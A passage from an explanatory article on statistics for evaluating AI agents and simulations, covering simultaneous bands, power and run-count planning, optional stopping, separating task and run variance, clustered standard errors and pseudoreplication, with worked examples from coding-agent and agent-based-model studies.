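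A sup-t band uses the correlation between steps. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) describes how to build one by simulation. The analyst generates many plausible error curves from the estimated variances and correlations, records the largest error on each curve in standard errors, and replaces 1.96 with the value that 95% of these maxima fall below. According to *Simultaneous Inference Bands for Autocorrelations* (2025), the resulting band is never wider than Bonferroni's. But 20 runs are too few to estimate the correlations among 60 steps well, and *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* suggests falling back on Bonferroni when these estimates are unstable. The analyst can also shuffle whole runs between the two arms and record the largest t on each shuffled pair of curves, which preserves the correlation without estimating it.

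None of this is necessary if the researchers chose one step in advance, such as the balance on the last day.

### A test of one language model among 320 residents

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, ran t-tests at every step of a 60-step simulation. They used Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two groups of simulated residents live on a grid. Their grid had 400 cells, about 320 of them occupied. Residents are happy if at least 70% of their neighbors belong to their own group, and unhappy ones move to a random empty cell. In the standard version, all residents follow this rule exactly. In the other version, one resident uses a small language model, Qwen3.5 4b, to sort its neighbors into similar and different based on short messages such as "Sky is beautiful." The outcome, the share of happy residents, rose from about 0.65 to about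 1.0 in both versions.

Blando and colleagues used a program called MultiVeStA to set the number of runs. As Vandin, Giachini and colleagues (2021) explain in *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models*, it performs a block of runs, 20 by default, and calculates a confidence interval at each step. Once a step's interval is narrower than a width set by the user, the program leaves later runs out of that step's estimate. It adds blocks until every step's interval is narrow enough, then compares the two versions at each step with Welch's t-test. Blando and colleagues set the width to 0.1, and both versions met it at every step after the first 20 runs. They found no significant difference and concluded that the language model "does not change the model dynamics."

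That conclusion is too strong. If an interval is 0.1 (10 percentage points) wide after 20 runs, each version's standard error is 0.024, and the versions have to differ by about 0.07, or 22 residents, to reach significance. Only one resident uses the language model. If that resident were unhappy at every step, its unhappiness alone would lower the share of happy residents by 0.003. Its moves could also affect other residents, and the intervals were probably much narrower near the end, when almost everyone was happy. But the precision that Blando and colleagues asked for was far too coarse to detect the direct effect of one resident. They don't mention correcting for 60 tests, but that is harmless here because a correction would only have made a difference harder to find.

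Blando and colleagues' separate checks of the language model provide limited support. In the hardest check, with three neighbors, the model sorted correctly in all six attempts. The Wilson interval for that result is 61% to 100%, but it assumes independent attempts, and these six repeated two prompts at temperature 0. To keep the running time manageable, they let only one resident use the language model. Even so, the 20 runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the standard version.

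The stopping rule is reasonable because it depends on the precision of each estimate and not on which version is ahead, so it doesn't amount to running trials until a result is significant. It can stop too early when rare failures matter, though. Agent C, which collapses in one run in 20, has a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without a collapse. Its interval would then be about one point wide and centered on 60, although the true mean is 57. A program set to stop at a width of two points would stop there. The width also has to suit the units. MultiVeStA's default of 0.1 means 10 percentage points for a success rate but ten cents for a bank balance in dollars.

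### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

A non-significant test means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. For example, the interval for a 6-task gap between A and B extends up to 12.9 tasks.

*Statistical Model Checking of NetLogo Models* (Pangallo, Giachini and Vandin, 2025) shows how too few runs can make a simulation appear to agree with data. The paper compares the simulated number of households in an Arizona valley between the years 800 and 1350 with the historical record. With 15 runs, the confidence intervals for 1050 to 1150 were wide enough to contain the record, so an analyst could have concluded that the simulation matched history. With the 100 to 600 runs that MultiVeStA used for the same period, the intervals were narrower and excluded the record.

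*Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (2026) draws a similar inference from a non-significant result. It compares simulated economic growth under different settings and finds significant differences in six of seven comparisons, with power above 0.85. The seventh comparison raises the parameter that sets how local knowledge is, from 3 to 5. No step shows a significant difference, and the paper suggests that the effect levels off. The effect may level off, but the result would be the same if the difference were too small for the test to detect.

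Vandin and colleagues advise calculating the test's power for a difference at least as large as the chosen interval width, which is 0.1 in the segregation study. If both versions' intervals were exactly that wide, the test would detect a true difference of 0.1 about 82% of the time, but it would detect a difference of 0.003 hardly more often than the 5% false alarm rate. To support a claim that two versions behave alike, researchers have to decide how small a difference is negligible and show that the interval for the difference stays within that limit, as in equivalence tests.

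## How many trials a comparison needs

The number of trials a comparison needs depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect, how much scores vary between trials, and how often the researchers are willing to let the test give a wrong answer.

### The planning formula

Suppose each arm has n runs and both agents have the same run-to-run standard deviation, σ. The standard error of the gap between their averages is then σ√(2/n). At the 0.05 threshold, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true gap is δ, the observed gap falls above δ half the time and below it half the time, so a δ exactly at the cutoff gives 50% power. For 80% power, δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the cutoff, because a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean only 20% of the time:

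δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per arm:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² σ²/δ²

The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. The significance threshold sets z₁, which is 1.96 for p < 0.05 and 2.58 for p < 0.01. The power sets z₂, which is 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%. With the usual 0.05 and 80%, the formula reduces to 15.7 × (σ/δ)². Detecting a gap half as large therefore takes four times as many runs. Agents A and B had five runs each, but with σ = 4.74 and a true gap of 7 tasks, the formula gives 7.2, which rounds up to 8 runs per agent.

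Jarmak recommends setting δ to the smallest improvement that would change the engineering decision, and writing it down before the results arrive. The observed gap is a bad substitute because power calculated from it adds no information beyond the p-value. For A and B it gives slightly more than 50% power, and any result with p just under 0.05 would give about the same figure.

### How much coding agents vary

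Bjarnason and colleagues measured σ for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-repair problems. They combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, for 60,000 attempts. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across configurations, with a median of 1.5.

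Most papers on such agents report a single run. If the standard deviation across runs is 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time, so a published gain of 2 or 3 points between single runs is weak evidence of progress.

At temperature 0, the standard deviations were still 1.0 to 1.8 points. They were larger than at the model's normal temperature in four of six configurations and smaller in none. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, though, so this doesn't show that temperature 0 makes agents less consistent.

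Runs at temperature 0 still diverged, but later. For one agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56. In one pair of runs by another agent at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent went straight to a file it assumed was the right one and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

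Only tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails contribute to σ. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. If the agent had an independent 34.4% chance of solving each task, σ would be 2.1 points. The actual σ was 1.5 points, because the agent nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others.

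A smaller benchmark has a larger σ. With 30 similar tasks instead of 500, σ would be about 6.1 points, and detecting a 2-point gain would take 148 runs per arm, about as many task attempts as nine runs of the full 500.

Bjarnason and colleagues used the planning formula to calculate the runs per arm for 80% power at p < 0.05:

| True gain | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
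| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the median spread, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per arm, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. With a significance threshold of 0.01, these rise to 14 and 53. The 80 runs on the researchers' own hardware took about 3,500 GPU hours, or 44 per run, so comparing two arms with 36 runs each would take more than 3,000 GPU hours.

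The formula assumes that run scores are roughly normal. Eleven of the 12 sets of scores passed a test of normality, though with ten runs that test would detect only large departures.

### When the formula gives one or two runs

The lower rows of the table are unreliable because the formula assumes σ is known, while a t-test has to estimate it from the runs. One run per arm gives no estimate, since the sample standard deviation divides by n − 1, which is zero. An entry of 1 makes sense only if many earlier runs of the same agents have established σ. In that case, a 10-point gap between single runs at σ = 1.5 is 4.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to noise.

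The table lists two runs per arm for a 5-point gain at σ = 1.5. Two runs per arm leave at most two degrees of freedom, so t has to exceed 4.30 rather than 1.96. With Student's t-test, the power would be about 45%, not 80%. Welch's test would have less power, because its degrees of freedom can fall close to one, where the critical value is 12.7. A third run per arm raises the power of Student's test to about 86%.

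The error is small in the upper rows. With the t-distribution, the 2-point gain takes 10 runs instead of 9, and the 1-point gain takes 37 instead of 36. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a study of models that revise their own scaffolds, compares the two methods for a paired design. The exact calculation adds two observations in every case, which matters when the total rises from 12 to 14 but hardly matters when it rises from 124 to 126.

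Researchers who want to show that two methods perform equally well also have to plan how many runs they need. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) revisit a comparison of two training methods, each run twice. The scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 was inconclusive. They calculate that this design had about a 3% chance of demonstrating equivalence, and that 80% power would have required 12 runs per method even if the methods were identical.

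### Estimating the spread from a pilot

Researchers usually estimate the standard deviation, σ, from a few preliminary runs, called a pilot. Colas and colleagues give an example in which a comparison needs 17 runs per arm, but a five-run pilot could easily underestimate σ by 40%. The formula would then give 7 runs per arm, and the power would be a little under 50%. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives.

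Knopov and Shvai's experiments suggest a more systematic safeguard: planning with an upper confidence bound on the variance, calculated from the pilot. Suppose a five-run pilot gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the target is a 2-point gain. The one-sided 80% upper bound on the standard deviation is 2.3 points, which raises the plan from 9 runs per arm to 22. If the same estimate came from 20 pilot runs, the bound would be about 1.8 points and the plan would be 13 runs per arm. A larger pilot therefore makes up for some of its runs by reducing the number planned for the comparison.

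A planned number of runs is no more precise than the estimate of σ used to calculate it. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech recognition, calculates that detecting one difference between accents would take 94 training runs per configuration. It estimates σ from six runs, so it describes its figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude and interprets 94 as "more than anyone will train".

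### What low power does to published results

Suppose a change to a coding agent truly raises its score by 1 point, σ is 1.5, and a laboratory uses five runs per arm. The power is about 15%, so most such experiments would miss the gain. The observed gap usually has to exceed about 2.2 points to be significant, and the significant results would average about 2.3 points, more than twice the true gain. If journals and company blogs report mainly significant results, readers will mostly see exaggerated gains.

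When power is very low, significant results can also point in the wrong direction. If the true gain were 0.3 points, the same experiment would have about 6% power. Its significant results would overstate the gain more than sixfold, and about a fifth of them would favor the worse agent. Statisticians call the overstatement a Type M (magnitude) error and the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, also with 6% power, in which significant results were 9.7 times too large on average and 24% had the wrong sign.

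As power rises, significant results soon rarely have the wrong sign, but they still exaggerate the size of the effect. In an example from *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019), about 3% of significant results have the wrong sign at 10% power, while at 40% power significant results still overestimate the effect by 58% on average. Confidence intervals don't fully correct for this. According to *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020), when power is below 50%, the intervals around significant results contain the true value less often than they should.

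An exaggerated estimate can also make the follow-up study too small. A second laboratory that plans for the published 2.3-point gain would calculate that it needs 7 runs per arm, but detecting the true 1-point gain takes 36. With 7 runs per arm, the study would have about 21% power, so it would probably fail to replicate a real improvement.

In Jarmak's first run, one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on five tasks, mostly because of a 0.300 advantage on a single task. When Jarmak ran each configuration three times, the lead was only 0.0035, which was not significant, and the advantage on that task was zero. The 0.300 advantage had come from a low baseline score in the first run.

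### Earlier debates over the number of runs

Researchers who simulate organizations and markets faced this problem before LLM agents existed. Their agent-based models consist of many simple actors following programmed rules, and random events make each run different. In *Controlling for false negatives in agent-based models*, Secchi and Seri (2016) reviewed 75 experiments from 69 articles published between 2010 and 2013. They classified 42 as underpowered, 10 as overpowered and 4 as adequate, and couldn't calculate power for the other 19. Only one article had used a power analysis to choose the number of runs. In the others, the number of runs per configuration ranged from 4 to 10,000.

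The articles rarely gave the size of the effects they were looking for, so Secchi and Seri assumed two sizes. They measured effect size as the spread of the true means across configurations divided by the run-to-run standard deviation. With two arms, this is half of δ/σ. At the 0.05 threshold, average power was 0.53 for the small size (0.1) and 0.84 for the medium size (0.3), compared with the usual target of 0.80.

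The count of 42 depends on using the small effect size. For a coding agent with σ = 1.5, that is a gap of only 0.3 points, which many developers would not mind missing. But even at the medium effect size, 14% of the experiments that could be assessed had less than 50% power.

Secchi and Seri give two formulas for comparing J configurations with an effect size of ES. The first is a mathematical approximation that works best when J is not too large and the desired power is high. The second is simpler and gives the runs per configuration for 95% power at a threshold of 0.01:

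n ≈ 14.091 × J^(−0.640) × ES^(−1.986)

Seri and Secchi (2017), in *How Many Times Should One Run a Computational Simulation?*, fitted a formula for the number of runs per configuration to 3,909 exact calculations and report a maximum error of 4.83% across them. For two configurations and a small effect, the formula gives 875 runs each, close to the 891 from the two-arm formula. They also check it on three configurations with an effect size of 0.25, where it gives 109.5 against an exact value of 111.7.

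They chose 95% power and a 0.01 threshold because modelers control their simulations closely and can usually add runs easily. They warn against running far too many, though. In a two-arm comparison, this standard requires about 2.3 times as many runs as the usual one. At σ = 1.5, detecting a 2-point gain would take 21 runs per arm instead of 9. This argument for more runs is weaker for LLM agents, since a run can take 44 GPU hours.

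Reinforcement learning researchers have debated how many random seeds a comparison needs. According to Colas and colleagues, every paper that *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and some averaged only their best runs. That paper suggested power analysis instead of recommending a single number. Colas and colleagues gave an example in which comparing two algorithms after five runs each produced p = 0.10. Their power analysis suggested ten runs, and with ten the p-value was 0.0037. But they had set δ to the gap observed in the five-run pilot, so if the pilot had exaggerated the gap, they would have planned too few runs.

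### Adding runs until p falls below 0.05

Suppose agents A and B differ by 6 tasks after five runs each, with p = 0.08. Adding five more runs per agent and testing again raises the false alarm rate. If the agents are equally good, the first test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and each later test adds to that chance. Testing after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 runs per agent, and stopping at the first p < 0.05, gives a false alarm about 14% of the time. With ten equally spaced tests the rate is about 19%, and if testing continues without limit, a false alarm is eventually certain.

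A published p-value doesn't show whether the researchers tested early and then added more runs. A paper may report 15 runs per arm and p = 0.04 without mentioning earlier tests at 5 and 10 runs. The usual calculation assumes that the researchers would have stopped at 15 whatever the earlier results were.

The simplest solution is to fix the number of runs in advance and test once. If the result is inconclusive, the researchers can plan a larger experiment, analyze only the new runs, and report both experiments.

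A group sequential test checks the results at planned points and allows the experiment to stop early. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, each check uses a threshold stricter than 0.05. With Pocock's method and five equally spaced checks, the experiment can stop at the first check where p is below about 0.016. For 80% power, the maximum number of runs is about 23% higher than in a fixed plan, but the experiment will usually stop well before that when the true gap is large.

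*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to benchmark questions. The method requires independent observations, an approximately normal test statistic and a number of looks fixed in advance. The normal approximation is reasonable for the paper's batches of 100, but not for a first look after five agent runs, where the p-values should come from a t-test.

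Some Bayesian statisticians say the stopping rule doesn't matter. As *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains, a posterior distribution depends only on the prior and the data, so it is the same whether the researchers planned 15 runs or stopped there because they liked the result. That is correct, but it doesn't limit how often researchers will declare a winner between two equal agents. Setting that limit still requires accounting for how often they check the results. Stopping once an interval reaches a set width, as MultiVeStA does, is less of a concern.

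*AdaStop* (2023) presents a sequential test for deciding how many times to run each of several reinforcement learning agents before ranking them. It covers comparisons on a single task and leaves multiple tasks, the usual case for LLM agents, to later work.

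## Repeating the same tasks and sampling new ones

Repeating the same tasks makes a comparison more precise only for those tasks. The p-value of 0.048 for agents A and B came from running each agent five times on the same 100 tasks, so it doesn't show how the agents would have compared on a different 100. A general claim about tasks of that kind requires testing many of them.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes an extreme case in which model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, model B answers 52, and neither ever changes an answer. Every rerun shows the same two-question lead, so B is certainly better on these questions. But if each model has a 50% chance of getting a randomly chosen question right, its score on a new set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions, so B's lead could easily disappear or reverse.

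Sometimes the narrower claim, about a fixed set of tasks, is enough. Wang gives the examples of a driving test whose questions are public, and of specific open problems that people want solved. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), a benchmark of agents that write code for other agents to use, reports a "rerun standard error" for its main score and explains that the resulting interval applies to its fixed set of tasks. Most papers don't state which claim their error bars support.

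Psychologists have the same problem when all their subjects see the same words or pictures. Chang and Lane, in *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects*, point out that the results of an analysis that treats these stimuli as fixed can't be extended to other stimuli. Adding subjects doesn't solve this problem, just as running agents more times on the same tasks doesn't.

### The task part and the run part

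Miller treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of tasks. An agent's score on task i in one run is xᵢ + εᵢ. Here xᵢ is the agent's average over endless repetitions of that task, and εᵢ is the chance deviation in this run, with variance σᵢ². If the agent attempts each of n tasks K times, the variance of its overall average is

[Var(x) + E(σᵢ²)/K] / n

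Var(x) measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this agent. E(σᵢ²) is the variance between repetitions of one task, averaged over tasks. Repeating each task more times reduces only the second term's contribution to the variance of the mean score, while adding tasks reduces both contributions.

In Miller's example, the agent's chances of passing the tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the average variance between runs of the same task is 1/6. Two runs per task remove a third of the total variance and four remove half, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds.

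The coding agent that averaged 34.4% in the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues had a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points. For the 500 tasks it attempted, the standard error of its ten-run average is 1.5/√10 = 0.47 points. For new tasks of the same kind, the calculation goes as follows, with variances in squared percentage points:

- One attempt at a randomly chosen task succeeds with probability 0.344, so the variance of a single run on 500 random tasks is 34.4 × 65.6/500 = 4.51.
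- The run part of this is 1.5² = 2.25.
- The task part is the rest, 4.51 − 2.25 = 2.26.
- Ten runs divide only the run part by ten, which leaves 2.26 + 0.225 = 2.49.
- The standard error is √2.49 = 1.58 points.

The 95% interval is therefore about 33.3% to 35.5% for these tasks and 31.3% to 37.5% for new ones. With a single run, the standard error for new tasks would have been 2.1 points. Nine more runs reduced it to 1.6, and unlimited runs would only bring it down to 1.5.

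The figure of 1.58 is approximate, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs can easily be a quarter too high or too low, which would put the answer anywhere from 1.2 to 1.8. Researchers with the task-level results can avoid this problem by averaging the ten attempts at each task and dividing the standard deviation of the 500 averages by √500, as Miller recommends.

The phrase "new tasks of the same kind" is also somewhat idealized, because benchmark designers rarely draw tasks at random from a defined population. The wider interval describes what might have happened if the same designers had collected another 500 tasks in the same way. This is more useful than a statement about these 500, but it doesn't cover every coding job.

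### Counting reruns as new tasks

For ten runs of 500 tasks, the standard error is 0.47 points for a claim about those tasks and 1.58 points for a claim about new ones. Treating the 5,000 attempts as independent observations gives √(34.4 × 65.6/5,000) = 0.67 points, which is too large for the first claim and far too small for the second. This pooled formula is correct for one attempt at each of 5,000 different tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) includes it in its recommended procedures, although a later formula in the paper correctly separates the task and run parts.

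In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) test whether a compressed model has become less accurate than the original, using only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails. If compression did no harm, each of these tasks is equally likely to favor either model, like a coin toss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original alone solves six tasks and the compressed model alone solves four. The probability of at least six heads in ten tosses is 0.38, so this result is hardly evidence of harm.

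Now suppose the models run at temperature 0 and every rerun gives identical results. If the analyst counts ten reruns as new tasks, the split becomes 60 to 40 and the p-value falls to 0.03. With 100 reruns, it becomes 600 to 400 and the p-value is below one in a billion. The extra runs add no information. The original's lead on these tasks was already certain, and it is still just as uncertain whether it would lead on others.

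Kübler and colleagues' remedy is to average each model's runs on each task, then compare the task averages. They tried this on a small open model from OpenAI, with 24 runs per question. A plain rerun scored 0.47 points higher than the first time, and the test showed no sign of harm (p = 0.76). When they restricted how much text the model could process, its score fell by 7 points and the p-value was 0.00001, the smallest that their 100,000 random shuffles could produce.

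### Clustered standard errors and the design effect

A clustered standard error handles repeated runs without averaging them first. A cluster is a group of related observations, such as all runs of one task. The analyst calculates how far each score s is from the overall mean s̄, adds up these deviations within each cluster, and squares the totals. With N observations in all, the standard error is

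√[Σ over clusters (Σ within cluster (s − s̄))²] / N

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks five times each, and always passes five of them and always fails the other five. Each attempt deviates from the mean of 0.5 by +0.5 or −0.5, so each task's cluster of five attempts totals +2.5 or −2.5. The squares of the ten totals add up to 62.5, so the standard error is √62.5/50 = 0.158, the same as for ten independent observations. Treating the 50 attempts as independent would give 0.071.

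If the deviations within a cluster tend to cancel out, the totals stay small and clustering makes little difference. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the observations in a cluster are. It is the share of the variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = Var(x) / [Var(x) + E(σᵢ²)]

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. With n clusters of m observations each, it is Miller's variance, with K = m, divided by the variance of nm independent observations:

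[m Var(x) + E(σᵢ²)] / [Var(x) + E(σᵢ²)] = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

When ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and every rerun counts as a new observation. The design effect rises to m when ρ is 1, as in Kübler and colleagues' extreme case, where reruns add nothing. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. For example, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a design effect of 1.5 makes an interval about 22.5% wider.

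For the coding agent, ρ is 2.26/4.51 = 0.50 and the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.50 = 5.5. Multiplying the pooled standard error of 0.67 by √5.5 gives 1.58 again. Dividing the 5,000 attempts by the design effect, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) does for repeated trials, gives the equivalent of about 900 independent attempts. The design effect can be much larger. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) estimates that it is 30.8 for 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, which makes them equivalent to about 812 independent observations.

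Mustahsan and colleagues measured ρ for agents by running most of them 64 times per question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on a sample of 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from documents. These values are useful for planning. But Mustahsan and colleagues are mistaken to advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if ρ also rises. An agent that passes each task 95% of the time is quite dependable, yet its ρ is zero because the tasks don't differ in difficulty.

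### Tasks that share a source

Even different tasks can be clustered. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when clustering them by passage. At that ratio of about three, the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

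Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, kept the number of problems the same and varied the number of sources. GSM-Symbolic contains school mathematics problems generated from templates, so one template produces many variants of a problem. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from different numbers of templates and scored a small mathematics model on them:

| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
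|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, because its formula uses the number of problems but does not account for which templates they came from. With ten templates, the interval missed the model's true average about half the time.

About three quarters of the variance lay between templates (ρ = 0.74). At that value, the design effect predicts a standard deviation 2.8 times as large with ten templates as with 100, but the actual ratio was 3.5. Qiu explains that GSM-Symbolic has only 250 templates, so sets of 100 overlap heavily and their scores vary less than they would with an unlimited supply. Part of the increase in standard deviation from 2.7 to 9.2 therefore comes from this overlap, which lowers the figure for 100 templates.

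The effect is much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in the coding example, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software repositories. Across the public results of 129 systems, the standard deviation for 40 randomly chosen tasks was 7.1 points, and it rose to 9.0 when 20 tasks came from each of two repositories. The ordinary interval's coverage fell from 95% to 83% when all 40 came from one repository. On this benchmark, ρ was only about 0.037, and much of that was because some repositories have harder tasks. Two tasks from one repository can involve different bugs, whereas two variants of a template need nearly the same solution.

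Clustering the analysis by source works only if there are enough sources. Qiu tried a bootstrap that resamples whole repositories instead of single tasks. With two repositories, its 95% interval covered the true score 53% of the time. With one, it never did, because every resample contained the same tasks. Coverage returned to 94–95% when Qiu estimated ρ from other systems' results on the same benchmark and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect.

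Vending-Bench 2 has the same limitation because it simulates a single business. Five runs show how much an agent's final balance varies in that business, but the benchmark has no comparable results from other businesses to show how much the balance would vary between them.

### How much repeated running can buy

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the two parts of the variance for 16 language models on 99 recent programming problems. Each model attempted every problem five times with each of two prompts, for 15,840 runs. The pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for these 99 problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones. GPT-4.1 solved 59.6%, and its correct 95% interval was 4.1 points wide for these problems and 18.2 for new ones, while its pooled interval was 8.6 points wide. The intervals for new problems were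 too wide to separate 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking.

The "variance ceiling" is the variance with one run per task divided by the variance with unlimited runs, or 1 + E(σᵢ²)/Var(x). Among the 14 models with consistent settings, it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. Since the width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by 14%, and any model's by at most about 23%. Repetition helped little because on about 80% of the problems, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five.

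These figures come from a low temperature (0.3, where the model allowed it) and from models that wrote one answer without using tools. Agents can be either more or less consistent. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range coding model, GLM-5.1, five times on 32 test cases and got mixed results on 16 of them. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully solved 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. From those counts, the standard error is about 0.6 points for the same 50 tasks and 4.6 points for new ones. The same calculation gives a ceiling for GPT-6 Astra, and the worked example gives one for the coding agent:

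| Case | Variance ceiling | Most that reruns can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Miller's evenly spread tasks | 3.0 | 42% |
| Coding agent from Bjarnason and colleagues | 2.0 | 29% |
| Median model in Zhou and colleagues | 1.34 | 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra in *cua-speedrun* | 1.08 | 4% |

All four rows concern a single agent's score. Repeating tasks can reduce uncertainty more when two agents attempt the same tasks and are compared task by task, because much of the difference in task difficulty cancels out. Wang finds that the variation between runs is then usually larger than the variation between tasks. The calculations also assume that runs are independent, which may not be true if agents interact or share memory.

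If the number of attempts is fixed and adding tasks takes no extra work, the best way to estimate how an agent performs on new tasks is to attempt as many tasks as possible once each. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways of using 400 attempts when the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task. Attempting 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% smaller than attempting ten tasks 40 times each.

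New tasks usually aren't free, since someone has to write them and check that they can be solved. Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of runs per task as

√[(run part / task part) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run)]

On their benchmark, repetition is worthwhile once a new problem takes more resources than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem is best when a new problem takes the resources of roughly 70 to 90 runs. For the coding agent, whose variance between runs is about equal to its variance between tasks, repetition would be worthwhile once a new task took more resources than one run. One run per task is enough to calculate an interval for new tasks, but estimating the two variances separately requires at least two runs per task, and Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot with two or three.

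## Trials that share a history and trials matched on purpose

Twenty agents that live in one simulated town don't provide twenty independent observations. News that reaches one agent may change what the others do, so their scores can rise and fall together.

Hurlbert (1984) coined the term pseudoreplication for this problem in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. It means testing a treatment's effect as if several measurements from one experimental unit came from several units. An experimental unit is whatever receives a treatment independently of other units, such as a pond, a plot of land or a simulated town. Of the 101 ecological experiments in Hurlbert's survey that used significance tests, 48 involved pseudoreplication.

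In one of Hurlbert's examples, an ecologist tests a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. The ecologist sprays half of a field and counts beetles at several spots in each half. The halves differed slightly before spraying, with 52 beetles per square meter in one and 50 in the other. A t-test finds a significant difference 6% of the time with 3 counts per half, 16% with 30, and 88% with 300. The halves do differ, but not because of the herbicide. If the ecologist instead sprays small plots chosen at random across the field, the false alarm rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

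### Five towns or a hundred residents

Researchers can easily make the same mistake with agents. They might simulate one town per agent and count each resident as a separate trial, or follow a single episode and count each step as one. They might also simulate several towns per agent but pool all the residents, which discards information about how much towns differ.

Suppose researchers fill five towns with copies of one agent and five with copies of another, with 20 residents in each town (invented numbers). The first agent's towns average 54, 60, 47, 57 and 52 points, and the second agent's average 50, 44, 56, 53 and 47. Within every town, the residents' scores have a standard deviation of 9. The gap between the two agents is 4 points however the researchers count, but Welch's test gives very different results:

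| Observation | n per arm | Standard error of the gap | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 100 | 1.39 | 2.88 | below 0.005 |
| Town | 5 | 3.07 | 1.30 | 0.23 |

If the agents were equally good and towns varied this much, counting each resident as a separate trial would produce a false alarm more than a third of the time, and about three quarters of the time with 200 residents per town. Even an unlimited number of residents per town would only reduce the correct standard error from 3.07 to about 2.8, while doubling the number of towns would reduce it to about 2.2.

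Hurlbert recommends averaging the measurements within each unit and testing the averages. For experiments with only one unit per treatment, he recommends showing the averages and their spread without a significance test.

### Clones that talked for 30 rounds

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether conversation changes agents in ways unrelated to the topic discussed. Each run had eight copies of Qwen3-122B, which differed only in a private brief about how to divide a budget. In one condition, the agents discussed the budget in pairs for 30 rounds. In the other, they received the same briefs but never talked. All agents answered a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. An agent's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in its five trait scores.

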